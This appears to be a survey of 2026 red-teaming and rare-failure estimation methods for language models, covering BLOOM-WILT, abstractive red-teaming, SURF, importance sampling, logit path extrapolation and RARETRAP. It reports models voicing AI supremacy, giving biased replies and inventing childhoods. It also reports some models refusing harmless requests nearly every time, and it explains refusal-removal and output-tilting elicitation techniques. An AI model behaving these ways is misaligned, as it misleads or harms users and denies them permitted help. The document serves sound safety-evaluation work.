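| Fixed boost for related words | yes | 64.7% | 44.9% |
| Adaptive input | yes | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Output tilting | yes | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | yes | 100.0% | 94.1% |

The scores fell for every method in which the original judge had helped choose the reply, and stayed about the same or rose for the two in which it had not. Selection by a fallible judge would produce this pattern, but Sonnet may simply be stricter about high scores, which were less common in the first two rows.

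The advantage of tilting is too large for either explanation to fully account for it. The benefit of adaptive input is less certain, since it shrank from 15 points to 11. Sonnet also scored the combined method slightly lower than tilting alone, so the main comparison offers no good evidence that adding adaptive input to tilting helps.

The two judges agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.90 to 0.95 on tilted transcripts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a reason for caution here too, because its judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still disagreed with people. One published transcript may have been scored wrongly. It scored 90% for political bias, but in the excerpt the model advises a museum to balance heroic stories of westward expansion with the displacement of Indigenous people. The judge may have reacted to something elsewhere in the conversation.

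The judge did at least distinguish between behaviours. Transcripts from the goblin search scored 69% on average for goblins and 10% to 12% for five of the seven unwanted behaviours. The other two scored higher, at 23% for deception and 32% for reinforcing delusions. Skapars and Manino think their description of delusions was too vague.

### A different safety ranking

The method also changed which models looked safest. These are the average scores over all eight behaviours, where a lower score means less of the behaviour.

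| Target | Plain, best of 8 | Both parts of BLOOM-WILT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 52% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53% | 96% |
| Phi-4-mini | 64% | 94% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72% | 95% |

With plain sampling, Qwen looked almost as safe as Gemma and much safer than Llama. With BLOOM-WILT, Qwen scored about the same as Llama and Phi, and Gemma's score was clearly different from theirs. The order of Qwen, Llama and Phi means little, because their scores are within two points of one another and close to the maximum.

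Skapars and Manino consider the new ranking more reliable because their method finds more examples. That is reasonable for testing whether plausible words can push a model into the behaviour. For a developer who wants to know which model misbehaves most often with ordinary users, the plain scores may be more informative, although Bloom's generator also tries to bring out the behaviour.

Gemma's low scores may not be a sign of safety either. Its goblin score barely moved, even though goblins are harmless and there is no obvious reason for safety training to suppress them. Skapars and Manino suggest that Gemma may be harder to steer or less varied in its replies. Gemma also received a weaker tilt. For goblins, β was 1 for Gemma, 3 for Qwen and 4 for the other two, because the researchers chose β for each model to limit the loss of token probability.

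A low average can also hide individual failures. Gemma averaged only 32% for self-harm encouragement, but its highest-scoring attempt reached 100% in the one scenario the researchers had picked in advance for publication.

Changing the judge can also change how models rank. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an earlier study of a single attack on two Claude models. With a rule-based judge, the success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Sonnet's check of BLOOM-WILT covered the methods on one model and one behaviour, so it doesn't test the ranking of the four models.

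### Where the method can be used

Output tilting requires the target model's next-token probabilities. A developer can get these for its own models, and anyone can get them for an open model, but an outside tester often receives only text. That tester could still use adaptive input, though the gain is smaller and less certain.

Tilting also requires the target to show the behaviour when instructed to. Skapars and Manino think this may explain the failure on self-harm encouragement in Gemma, which refused even when instructed. Training a model to refuse such instructions could therefore make tilting less effective, regardless of how the model behaves without them.

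All four targets were small, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that companies deploy. When a stronger generator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the scenarios and messages, tilting still gave a mean presence of 98% when scored by the original judge and 90% when scored by Sonnet.

Larger targets may also be better at recognising a test, and Skapars and Manino acknowledge that some of their scenarios are contrived. They suggest starting from real users' messages and extending conversations to ten or more turns. The method explores only the situations its generator produces, and real messages would also help with this limit, which tilting cannot remove.

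## Searching for kinds of user query instead of single prompts

A generator trained on real users' messages can reach situations that a list of invented scenarios leaves out. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, trained their generators on public chat data. BLOOM-WILT searches for individual transcripts, but abstractive red-teaming searches for a category of user queries, described in a few plain sentences, that often elicits unwanted behaviour.

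One category the researchers found for Claude Sonnet 4 consists of short requests in Chinese for a casual essay of a given length about the Spring Festival. The model often reminisced about a childhood in China, including a mother who started the holiday shopping two weeks early. This broke one of the study's principles, that an assistant should not imply it has a life history.

### Why a category is more useful than a prompt

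A single failing prompt says little about real use, because no later user is likely to type exactly those words. A category also covers queries that nobody has written yet. The number of failures to expect from it is

queries received × share that fall in the category × hit rate within the category.

Another category, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has four attributes: the query is in Russian, asks for the drawbacks of Paris, specifies that they be based on tourists' complaints, and sets the number of points. About 29% of the replies to new queries drawn from this category presented migrants as a problem. If a model received a billion queries a day and one in a million fitted this category, it would give about 290 such replies a day.

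Developers can also use a category's description to find a model's weak spots. Rahn and colleagues suggest using categories to write training data for those weak spots, or to build a classifier that flags risky queries while the model is in use. Rainbow Teaming also sorted prompts by kind, but kept only the most effective prompt in each cell of its grid.

### Two generators, a judge and a filter

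The team collected 1.4 million opening messages from public datasets, 51% of them from WildChat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each message in ten sentences beginning "The query", covering its tone, style, content and format. Any selection from the ten sentences is a category that contains the message. The team then used these pairs of messages and categories to train two copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B:

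- The *category generator* writes categories like those in the chat data.
- The *query generator* takes a category and writes a realistic message that fits it.

The judge is a reward model, a model trained to output a single number, and each principle has its own. To train it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote replies ranging from good to bad, and GPT-4.1-Mini picked the worse of two. The reward model learned scores r that predict these choices:

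probability that reply A is the worse one = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Only differences between scores matter. A reply that scores 2 points above another should be picked as the worse one 88% of the time, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or −4 and −6. Scores for different principles can't be compared.

A fourth model, the filter, rates how innocently the user is asking. A query rated below a chosen threshold gets the lowest possible score, no matter how bad the reply is. For the same reason, BLOOM-WILT gives lower scores when users ask for the behaviour directly.

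To score a category, the team draws 16 queries from it, gets one reply to each and averages the results:

category score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₆)/16.

### One round of Query-Category Iteration

The first of the two search methods, Query-Category Iteration, changes no model's weights:

1. Draw 240 random categories from the category generator, write one query for each, and score the target's replies. Keep the five queries with the highest scores.
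2. Have Claude 3.7 Sonnet read these queries and replies and write five attributes that the queries share. These form the new category.
3. Write 240 more queries. Forty have all five attributes, 160 come from looser versions with one to four of the attributes, and 40 come from new random categories.
4. Score the replies, add the new queries to the old five, keep the best five of them all, and return to step 2.

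This example shows a smaller version of one round in a search for the goblin habit, with invented scores, three queries kept instead of five, and two attributes. The best queries so far ask why a laptop is slow, in words for a six-year-old (2.4); why printers jam, in words for a child (1.9); and what to call a pub quiz team (1.1). The model that names the attributes can ignore queries that don't fit the pattern, so it leaves out the quiz team query and writes "The query asks why a device goes wrong" and "The query asks for an explanation for a child."

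| Source of the new query | What the user asks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | Why the wifi drops out at night, for a girl of seven | 3.1 |
| Both attributes | Why tablets run out of battery, for a child | 0.8 |
| Device only | Why a dishwasher leaves grit on the glasses | −1.5 |
| Child only | Why socks go missing in the wash, for a child | 3.6 |
| Random | A French translation of a menu | −4.0 |
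| Random | A bedtime story about a goblin | −10 (filter) |

The three best queries are now the ones about the socks, the wifi and the laptop. The next category might therefore be queries about anything that goes wrong around the house, still asking for an explanation suited to a child. The search would have missed the socks query if it had used only the full category.

The three queries average 3.0, but that is too high an estimate for the new category because the search kept them for their high scores. Scoring new queries from the category gives a fairer estimate. If four of them scored 3.0, 2.2, −0.6 and 1.8, the category score would be their average, 1.6.

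Each search quickly converges on one category of query, which depends largely on the search's random starting point. The team therefore ran 15 searches in parallel and reported the best category found.

### Training the category generator instead

The second method, Category-Level RL, uses reinforcement learning to update the category generator's weights. It draws a group of categories, scores each one, and compares each score with the average of the others. If three categories score 4, 1 and 1, the differences are 3, -1.5 and -1.5, so the update makes the first category more likely and the other two less likely.

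In DeepMind's 2022 experiment, the trained generator wrote the questions itself and ended up repeating the word "invisible". Here the query generator keeps its original weights, so the queries within a category stay varied. But the categories can become very narrow. Many of the highest-scoring ones specified a long list of attributes, and one specified more than ten.

### What 102,400 queries found

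Rahn and colleagues took their 12 principles from a published constitution for Claude, in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave. They looked for violations in seven models from 2024 and 2025: three Claude models, GPT-4.1-Mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B. The numerical comparison covered all 12 principles on Llama and three principles on the four non-Claude models.

The baseline drew categories at random from the category generator. Because that generator imitates the chat data, random sampling roughly simulates deployment. Every method could send up to 102,400 queries to the target. The table shows the score of the best category each method found, averaged over the four models.

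| Principle | Random sampling | Query-Category Iteration | Category-Level RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't advocate AI supremacy | 1.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Don't support illegal activity | −2.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Don't discriminate by religion | −1.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

The smallest gain over random sampling is about 3.6 points. When two replies' scores differ by that much, the reward model predicts that the higher-scoring one will be judged worse 97% of the time.

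Query-Category Iteration improved much faster than Category-Level RL at small budgets, so a tester with a limited budget has little reason to train a generator. The team says Category-Level RL usually finished slightly ahead, but it did so in only seven of the 12 combinations of model and principle behind the table. For religious discrimination, Query-Category Iteration finished ahead on all four models.

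If the winning category is chosen using the same 16 queries that produce its score, luck inflates that score. This should raise random sampling's score at least as much as the other methods' scores, because its budget covers 6,400 categories at 16 queries each.

More seriously, the comparison used scores without the filter. For the principle against abusing the user, the best category from Category-Level RL on GPT-4.1-Mini was users demanding insults in Spanish, which scored 9.1, compared with −1.5 for random sampling. The table therefore doesn't show how much the search helps with innocent queries, which it was built to find.

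With the filter on, the searches found failures that few testers would have thought to look for. When users asked Llama to predict the future, it often replied that AI would come to dominate humanity. When asked for funny names for women's courses, Claude Sonnet 4 responded with sexist stereotypes. We can't tell from these examples how many such categories the searches missed.

### How broad a category has to be

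The category score doesn't account for how many users send such queries. Adding an attribute often raises the score by narrowing the category to the queries that best elicit the behaviour, but it also reduces the number of users affected.

Rahn and colleagues studied this with the Spring Festival essays. They removed one attribute at a time, always the one that made the least difference to the hit rate. They first removed the brevity of the request, then the set length, the Chinese language and the casual style, until only the festival was left. The hit rate fell as they removed attributes.

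Suppose the full category is narrow, covering one query in ten million, and has a hit rate of 40%, while Spring Festival essays of every kind make up one query in 100,000 and have a hit rate of 5%. In a billion queries, the narrow category would produce 40 false childhoods and the broad one 500. The broad category must produce at least as many because it contains the narrow one. The narrow category is more useful for finding what triggers the behaviour, and the broad one for estimating how many users will see it.

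The Paris category was narrow too. The team tried five alternatives to each of its four attributes, such as Polish instead of Russian or Rome instead of Paris, and all 20 changes lowered the hit rate. The behaviour may still occur in neighbouring categories, but less often.

A developer could estimate a category's share of real traffic by having a model label a random sample of queries. But if the share is one in a million, the sample would need about three million queries to have a 95% chance of including one from the category.

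### Whose messages the generators learned from

The category generator learned which kinds of query are common from a particular group of users, who let WildChat's creators publish their conversations in exchange for free access to a chatbot. *WildChat* (2024) acknowledges that most users probably had links to the IT community, because the chatbot was on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine learning models. The chatbot may also have attracted more toxic messages because users were anonymous. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that heavy users are more dominant in WildChat than in a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs.

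Some of the traffic isn't ordinary conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later part of a larger WildChat release and used only conversations from before September 2024. Rahn and colleagues removed repetitive messages they found by hand, including many that told the chatbot to act as a "Midjourney Prompt Generator".

These biases matter less for finding a failure than for estimating how common it is. A model that invents a childhood when asked for an essay has a fault, no matter who asked. But the random-sampling baseline represents deployment only as well as its data does. WildChat is still somewhat useful as a stand-in for real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), using it identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time.

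The generators also learned only from opening messages, so they can't propose failures that build up over several turns or that depend on a system prompt, as most of the goblin mentions by OpenAI's models did.

### Mistakes that a whole category shares

Averaging 16 scores evens out the judge's occasional errors, but not an error that affects every query in the category. If the reward model wrongly gave high scores to all first-person essays, the search would home in on them and report a serious failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that attacks on single prompts can exploit a judge's false alarms in the same way.

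For the Paris and Spring Festival categories, the team also measured hit rates with a second judge, which answered a yes-or-no question about one specific behaviour. This is a clearer test than an abstract score, but the second judge was GPT-4.1-Mini. The reward model had been trained on GPT-4.1-Mini's choices, so the two could make the same errors.

Some of the violations are also debatable. A user who wants a casual essay about the Spring Festival may plan to present it as their own, in which case childhood memories would be suitable. Llama broke the principle against sexism when users asked for advertisements that authentically reflected the attitudes of the 1950s. A developer should read a few replies from each category before treating the category as a fault. This is quick, because there are far fewer categories than prompts.

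### A possible cause in the training data

Rahn and colleagues noticed that language, format and topic often combined in unexpected ways. For example, questions about the future of technology were far more likely to elicit claims of AI supremacy when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. The team suspects a cause that Murray, Qi and colleagues had proposed shortly before in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026). Allison Qi worked on both studies, so their agreement is not independent support.

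Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Developers combine many separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The model may also learn accidental patterns in a chunk. In the public post-training data for Tülu 3, an open model, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody asked for.

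The best evidence that such patterns cause the behaviour comes from a retraining experiment. Tülu 3 had learned from about 250 training examples to correct users who credited an invention to the wrong person, such as the aeroplane to James Watt. The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these corrections, or added questions that credited the right inventor and had proper answers, the models denied true claims less often but still rejected more than 90% of false ones.

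### Surfacing the failures by their attributes

Murray and colleagues built SURF to find such failures. It also searches through attributes of queries, starting with a fixed list taken from Tülu 3's training data. In each round, a model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes, and a judge scores the replies from 0 to 100. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and weights each attribute by the total score of the kept prompts that used it. Attributes with more weight are more likely to appear in the next round.

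Suppose SURF has kept three prompts. One combined formal wording with a yes-or-no question and scored 90, one combined formal wording with a historical topic and scored 80, and one had only the historical topic and scored 30. Each attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the prompts that have it, so formal wording has a weight of 170, the historical topic 110 and the yes-or-no question 90. The next draw has a 46% chance of picking formal wording. SURF only recombines attributes already on its list, whereas Query-Category Iteration has a model describe the pattern the prompts share.

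For example, it found that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no to "Is 5+8=13?" and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Each search produced 75 prompts, and the next table shows how many of them led to a real violation, for three kinds of failure and four of the seven models.

| Target | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request | Uses code unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 100% | 28% |
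| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 100% | 0% |
| Tülu 3 | 85% | 97% | 47% |

These are success rates for the search, not estimates of how often ordinary users would see the failures. A full search with the usual settings tries up to 108,000 prompts and returns only the best. The failures did not depend on exact wording, though. The team reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. The failure rate was typically in the tens of per cent, only slightly lower than for the originals.

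The boundary of a category can be hard to describe. Haiku wrongly answered no in all 20 attempts at "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but in none of the 20 attempts at "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The researchers found no clear pattern in which wordings failed. A category of questions about whether a simple sum is right would therefore mix prompts that nearly always fail with prompts that never do.

When the team added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, the failures became much rarer but did not disappear. A search that sends queries without a system prompt can therefore overstate how often users of a finished product will see these failures.

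The explanation is well supported for a few behaviours in Tülu 3, but much less well supported for the failures that Rahn and colleagues found. Murray and colleagues studied single replies and traced behaviours only to supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates example answers. Later reinforcement learning strengthened some of these behaviours and weakened others, with no clear pattern. Outsiders also can't search the training data of Claude or GPT-4.1-Mini for a matching chunk.

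The Paris replies could instead reflect an association the model learned before post-training, because Russian web pages about the city may mention migrants more often. For an open model such as Llama, a tester could investigate this by giving the same queries to the version released without post-training and checking whether its continuations show the same pattern.

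## Estimating rates too low to count

Searches such as SURF and BLOOM-WILT find examples of a behaviour but don't measure how often it occurs. Plain sampling can measure the rate, but soon becomes too expensive as the behaviour gets rarer. An estimate from k hits has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, so an error of 10% requires about 100 hits, which takes many more samples than the 3/p needed to see the behaviour once. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes ten million samples, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*.

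Three methods from 2026 avoid much of this computation. Each takes samples in a setting where the behaviour is common, then uses them to estimate the original rate. Importance sampling and logit path extrapolation sample replies to a fixed prompt to estimate its elicitation probability. RARETRAP samples prompts to estimate the share that produce the behaviour.

### The problem as posed in 2024

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the first clear statement of this problem for language models and called it low probability estimation. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property, given an exactly specified input distribution, when random sampling would almost never produce such an output.

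Wu and Hilton tested the methods on tiny models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings in eight styles, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and the "behaviour" was producing one particular token next. They ran more than four billion inputs of each style to find the true rates, then picked tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method had to estimate those rates with only 65,536 calls to the model.

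One group of methods used gradients to search for inputs that produced the token, then corrected the estimate for the bias this search introduced. Another group, which did not search for such inputs, recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turned 65,536 records into about four billion combinations. Both groups beat plain sampling, and the search methods did better on average.

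A search can estimate a rate only if it finds the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that the searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which is the most dangerous error in a safety test. They also found that the best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalised. Their own method had less bias than recombining activations and usually did better when over- and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombining could do better because it tended to overestimate.

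Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens are an unrealistic target, since a developer worried about one token could filter it out. The 2026 methods deal with whole replies.

### Weighting replies from an altered model

Importance sampling draws replies from a model that shows the behaviour often, then weights each reply to correct for the change of model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* creates this model by steering the target model. The researchers take the average difference between the target's activations on examples with and without the behaviour, and use it to push the activations towards the behaviour while the model writes.

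The weight of a reply y is

w(y) = probability of y under the target ÷ probability of y under the steered model.

A judge marks each of k replies as a hit (h = 1) or not (h = 0), and the estimate is

estimated rate = [h(y₁)w(y₁) + … + h(yₖ)w(yₖ)]/k.

Suppose a user asks why a laptop is slow, and only three replies are possible.

| Reply | Target | Steered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain explanation | 99.99% | 50% | 2.0 (not a hit) |
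| A goblin in the fan | 0.009% | 30% | 0.0003 |
| A goblin in the wifi | 0.001% | 20% | 0.00005 |

The target model mentions a goblin once in 10,000 replies. Ten replies from the steered model might include three that mention a goblin in the fan and two that mention one in the wifi. If each fan reply has a weight of 0.0003 and each wifi reply 0.00005, the estimated rate is (3 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.00005)/10, or exactly 1 in 10,000. Real replies are long and rarely repeat, so the software computes a separate weight for each one.

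The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions, but only if the steered model can produce every hit that the target can. BLOOM-WILT's output tilting would break this condition because its probability floor rules out some replies.

### How one large weight ruins an estimate

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the target can also give a fourth reply, about a goblin in the battery, with a probability of 0.004%. The steered model produces it only once in a million replies, so its weight is 40. This reply raises the true rate to 0.014%.

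In 999 out of 1,000 tests with 1,000 samples each, the battery goblin never appears, and the estimate is around 0.01%, nearly 30% too low. In the remaining test it appears once and adds 40/1,000, or 4%, to the estimate, making it almost 300 times too high. The average over all the tests is correct, but a tester runs only one, and a typical run would not reveal the problem because the reply that causes it is missing.

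Stronger steering produces more hits but makes such mismatches more likely. Longer replies make them worse, because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the target is 1.1 times as likely as the steered model to choose each token, a 100-token reply has a weight of about 13,800.

The researchers limit the weights in two ways. They can mix some of the target's own probabilities into the steered model's at every token. With an equal mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 2, though the product over many tokens still can. They can also have the steered model write only the beginning of the reply and the target finish it. If the target takes over after ten tokens in the example above, the weight falls from 13,800 to 2.6, because all later ratios are 1. They choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point on a sample of the prompts, then use the same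 settings for the remaining prompts.

### A tenfold saving, and what it was checked against

The main test used 313 harmful requests and five open models. The researchers compared estimates from 1,000 steered replies with counts from 10,000 ordinary replies to the same request. They report that importance sampling matched the counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

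They also tested two milder behaviours, flattery and making things up, on 20 leading questions each. One question is about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. The target may respond that it has found nothing, or it may invent details such as a Latin name and a habitat. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

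The check is weakest at low rates, where the method is most useful. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 10,000 replies contain about ten hits, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. At 1 in 10,000, they contain about one hit. The comparison also left out requests with a count of zero. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, which no feasible number of replies could confirm.

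The weights also magnify the judge's false alarms. In the laptop example, a plain explanation has a weight of 2. If the judge wrongly flags one plain explanation among 1,000 steered replies, the estimate rises by 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 times the true goblin rate. None of the judge checks described so far was large enough to rule out false alarms at that rate.

Even an accurate estimate covers only one wording of a request. Across the 25 rewordings of each request mentioned earlier, the estimated rate often varied by several powers of ten. For Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original requests produced at least one harmful reply in 100 attempts, compared with 61% when the researchers used the worst rewording of each. A developer who wants a rate for real use still has to sample many prompts.

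### Weighting questions and stories

The same weighting works for prompts. Kim and colleagues applied it to templates for school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. Failures were concentrated in a few versions. On a template about a juggler, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their program starts with random versions, samples more of the values that lead to failures, and weights the results to estimate the failure rate over all versions. It draws a fixed share of versions from the original distribution, which caps the weights. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10.

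The largest saving was 156-fold, but at that 10% share the median over 52 settings was just under threefold, and only six exceeded tenfold. The 156-fold saving came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where a failure was defined as a wrong majority vote over 16 answers. With a vote of four answers on the same template, there was almost no saving. A larger vote filters out random errors and leaves the versions of the template that the model consistently gets wrong, which are easier to target. If a habit were spread thinly over all prompts, as in the even goblin target, there would be no group of prompts to concentrate on.

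Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used a technique from statistical physics to estimate how often a tiny model trained to write children's stories would write one that was very hard to read. Their program takes a story about a rhinoceros, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It is more likely to keep the new version if a readability formula rates it as harder to read. The team ran the program with several strengths of this preference, then removed the known bias from the combined results.

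With about 400 million tokens for each method, this one could estimate probabilities several powers of ten below those that plain sampling could measure. Some of the hardest stories were gibberish, including one in which the name of a friend, Trurururu, took over the text. The estimates for the rarest stories were still shifting as the runs got longer, so the team trusts only their order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that changes gradually, because with only a yes-or-no check for goblins, the program could not tell whether a new ending was closer to including them.

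### Extending a line from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimate a rate without weighting individual replies. Their method, logit path extrapolation, needs a second version of the target model that shows the behaviour often. For Qwen 3 4B, they used an "abliterated" version, in which the internal direction associated with refusal has been removed.

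Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before the software turns them into probabilities. At each step, Pernice and Aranguri combine the scores from both versions:

mixed logit = α × target's logit + (1 − α) × variant's logit.

At α = 1 the mixture is the target, and at α = 0 it is the variant. In between, the behaviour becomes rarer as α rises. They found that the logarithm of its rate falls roughly in a straight line once the rate is below 50%. The procedure is as follows:

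1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards the variant in steps of 0.05, with 10 rollouts at each step, until at least half of them show the behaviour.
2. Turn back towards the target and run between 13 and 100 rollouts at each step, stopping when a step produces no hits.
3. Fit a line to the logarithm of the rate, using the steps below 50%, and extend it to α = 1.

Suppose the goblin rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 2.5% at α = 0.6. This increase of 0.1 divides the rate by four, so four more such steps, to the target at α = 1.0, give an estimated rate of about 1 in 10,000.

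Extrapolation magnifies small errors. A hundred rollouts at a rate of 2.5% might produce two hits or three. Two hits would lead to an estimate of about 1 in 31,000, and three to about 1 in 4,100. The real method reduces this error by fitting more than two points. But stopping at the first step without hits tends to bias the far end of the line upward, because the last steps are included in the fit only if they happen to produce at least one hit.

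### Why the line might bend

Pernice and Aranguri describe the straight line as an empirical finding that may not hold in other settings. The line would make sense if the behaviour depended on a single choice between two tokens, such as the first word of a refusal and the first word of an answer. The logarithm of the odds would then be exactly linear in α, and the odds of a rare event nearly equal its probability.

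The rate of a behaviour with two separate causes may not follow a line. Suppose that in the goblin example, a second source, a habit, also produces a goblin in 1 out of 1,000 replies from both the target and the variant. At α = 0.5 and 0.6, this source is hard to notice beside rates of 10% and 2.5%, so the line still predicts about 1 in 9,000 for the target, when the true rate is about 1 in 900. The variant does not amplify the second source, so the line dangerously underestimates the rate.

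This matters when choosing the variant. Removing refusals from a model is a sensible way to study whether it complies with harmful requests, but there is no reason to expect this to make the model mention goblins more often. A developer could instead try an earlier training checkpoint or a version with the Nerdy personality, and would then have to check the line again.

### What the 30-fold saving measures

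To test the methods, Pernice and Aranguri started with 200 harmful requests and kept those that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 rollouts. They then ran 100,000 rollouts for each remaining request and separated the requests the model complied with at least once from those it never did. Each method had to tell the two groups apart with far fewer rollouts.

They scored the methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen request from the group with hits receives a higher estimate than one from the group without. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the two groups are perfectly separated. Suppose a method gives estimates of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000 to two requests with hits, and 1 in 20,000 and 1 in a million to two without. It puts three of the four pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.75. If every estimate were 100 times too high, the AUROC would be the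 same.

Logit path extrapolation matched the AUROC of plain sampling with 20 times fewer rollouts when it used 100 rollouts at every value of α. Searching with 10 rollouts per step increased the reduction to 28 times, and varying the number used for the fit increased it to as much as 30 times. These reductions apply to ranking prompts, although the post presents them as applying to estimating how often the behaviour occurs. The post shows how the line fits individual requests but gives no average error for the estimated rates.

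Plain sampling is also especially bad at ranking requests. If a request has a rate of 1 in 10,000, 1,000 rollouts will show no hits 90% of the time, which leaves it tied with requests that never produce one. A method that gives each request a different nonzero estimate has an advantage even if the estimates are rough. A good ranking may be enough for a tester deciding which prompts to study more closely, but not for one who has to state a rate.

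The method also beat importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the abliterated model, without the mixing and switching that keep the weights stable. They have not shown that the method beats importance sampling with those techniques.

They suggest applying the method to a whole testing pipeline. A developer would run the generator and judge against each mixture, measure the hit rate where it is high, and extend the line to the target. This would estimate the expected hit rate over all the generator's prompts instead of the elicitation probability of a single prompt. They have not yet tested it.

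### RARETRAP's chain of stricter events

RARETRAP, which Eshra and colleagues published in September 2026, needs only the target's replies, whereas the methods for fixed prompts need access to its token probabilities. It begins with a fixed source of prompts. For each prompt, it draws 200 random numbers, and a fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the space where a small language model, the surrogate, represents its tokens. The tokens nearest to these points form a 40-token prompt. Small changes to the numbers lead to related prompts.

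The team studied two behaviours, replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Both have a graded score, so the program can approach the behaviour in stages. It uses subset simulation, which engineers published in 2001 for estimating small failure probabilities:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts, get a reply to each, and keep the 100 with the longest replies. The shortest of those replies sets the first threshold.
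2. Make small random changes to the numbers behind the 100 prompts. Accept a change only if the reply still reaches the threshold, and continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
3. Keep the top 100 and raise the threshold. Repeat until at least a tenth of the group reaches the final length, then count that share.

The rule for changing the numbers also preserves their original distribution, apart from the requirement to pass the threshold. The probability of the final event is then a product:

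P(final event) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(final event, given the last stage).

With three stages at 0.1 and a last share of 0.25, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5 in 10,000. The first group takes 1,000 replies and each of the next three takes 900 new ones, 3,700 in total. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have a 40% chance of finding no hits.

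A run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort came close to this example. Its final threshold was 6,000 tokens instead of 20,000.

| Minimum length of reply | Share of the current group reaching it |
|---|---|
| 492 tokens | 10% |
| 1,022 tokens | 10% |
| 2,243 tokens | 10% |
| 6,000 tokens | 23.3% |

The estimate is therefore 2.33 in 10,000. If all the prompts at each stage were independent, its relative standard error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need about 130,000 prompts to match that. The real error is larger, because each later group of 1,000 prompts descends from only 100.

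### When 200 evaluations are enough

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on overlong replies only. They report that RARETRAP can compute a probability with as few as 200 evaluations, though this figure applies only when the behaviour is common. RARETRAP first tries 200 prompts, and if at least 20 produce the behaviour, it reports the fraction that did and stops. This is ordinary counting, and it happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. For Phi-4-reasoning, all 200 prompts led to overlong replies. The rarer cases took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

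The team checked the estimates by comparing repeated runs with plain sampling in four cases. The averages of the repeated runs fell within the 95% intervals from plain sampling. The team claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons, although the product formula could in principle be applied to much lower rates.

Tied scores are another weakness. If many replies have the same score, the program can't separate the top tenth from the rest, so the assumed 10% is wrong. In one sensitivity test on Qwen3-14B, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two consecutive stages, and the team reported no estimate. Ties would be a much bigger problem with a judge that scores replies for goblins from 1 to 10, since most ordinary replies would score 1.

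### Rates for strings of tokens

RARETRAP's prompts are strings of tokens that a person would not write, which is one reason not to treat its estimates as rates in real use. Safety filters blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

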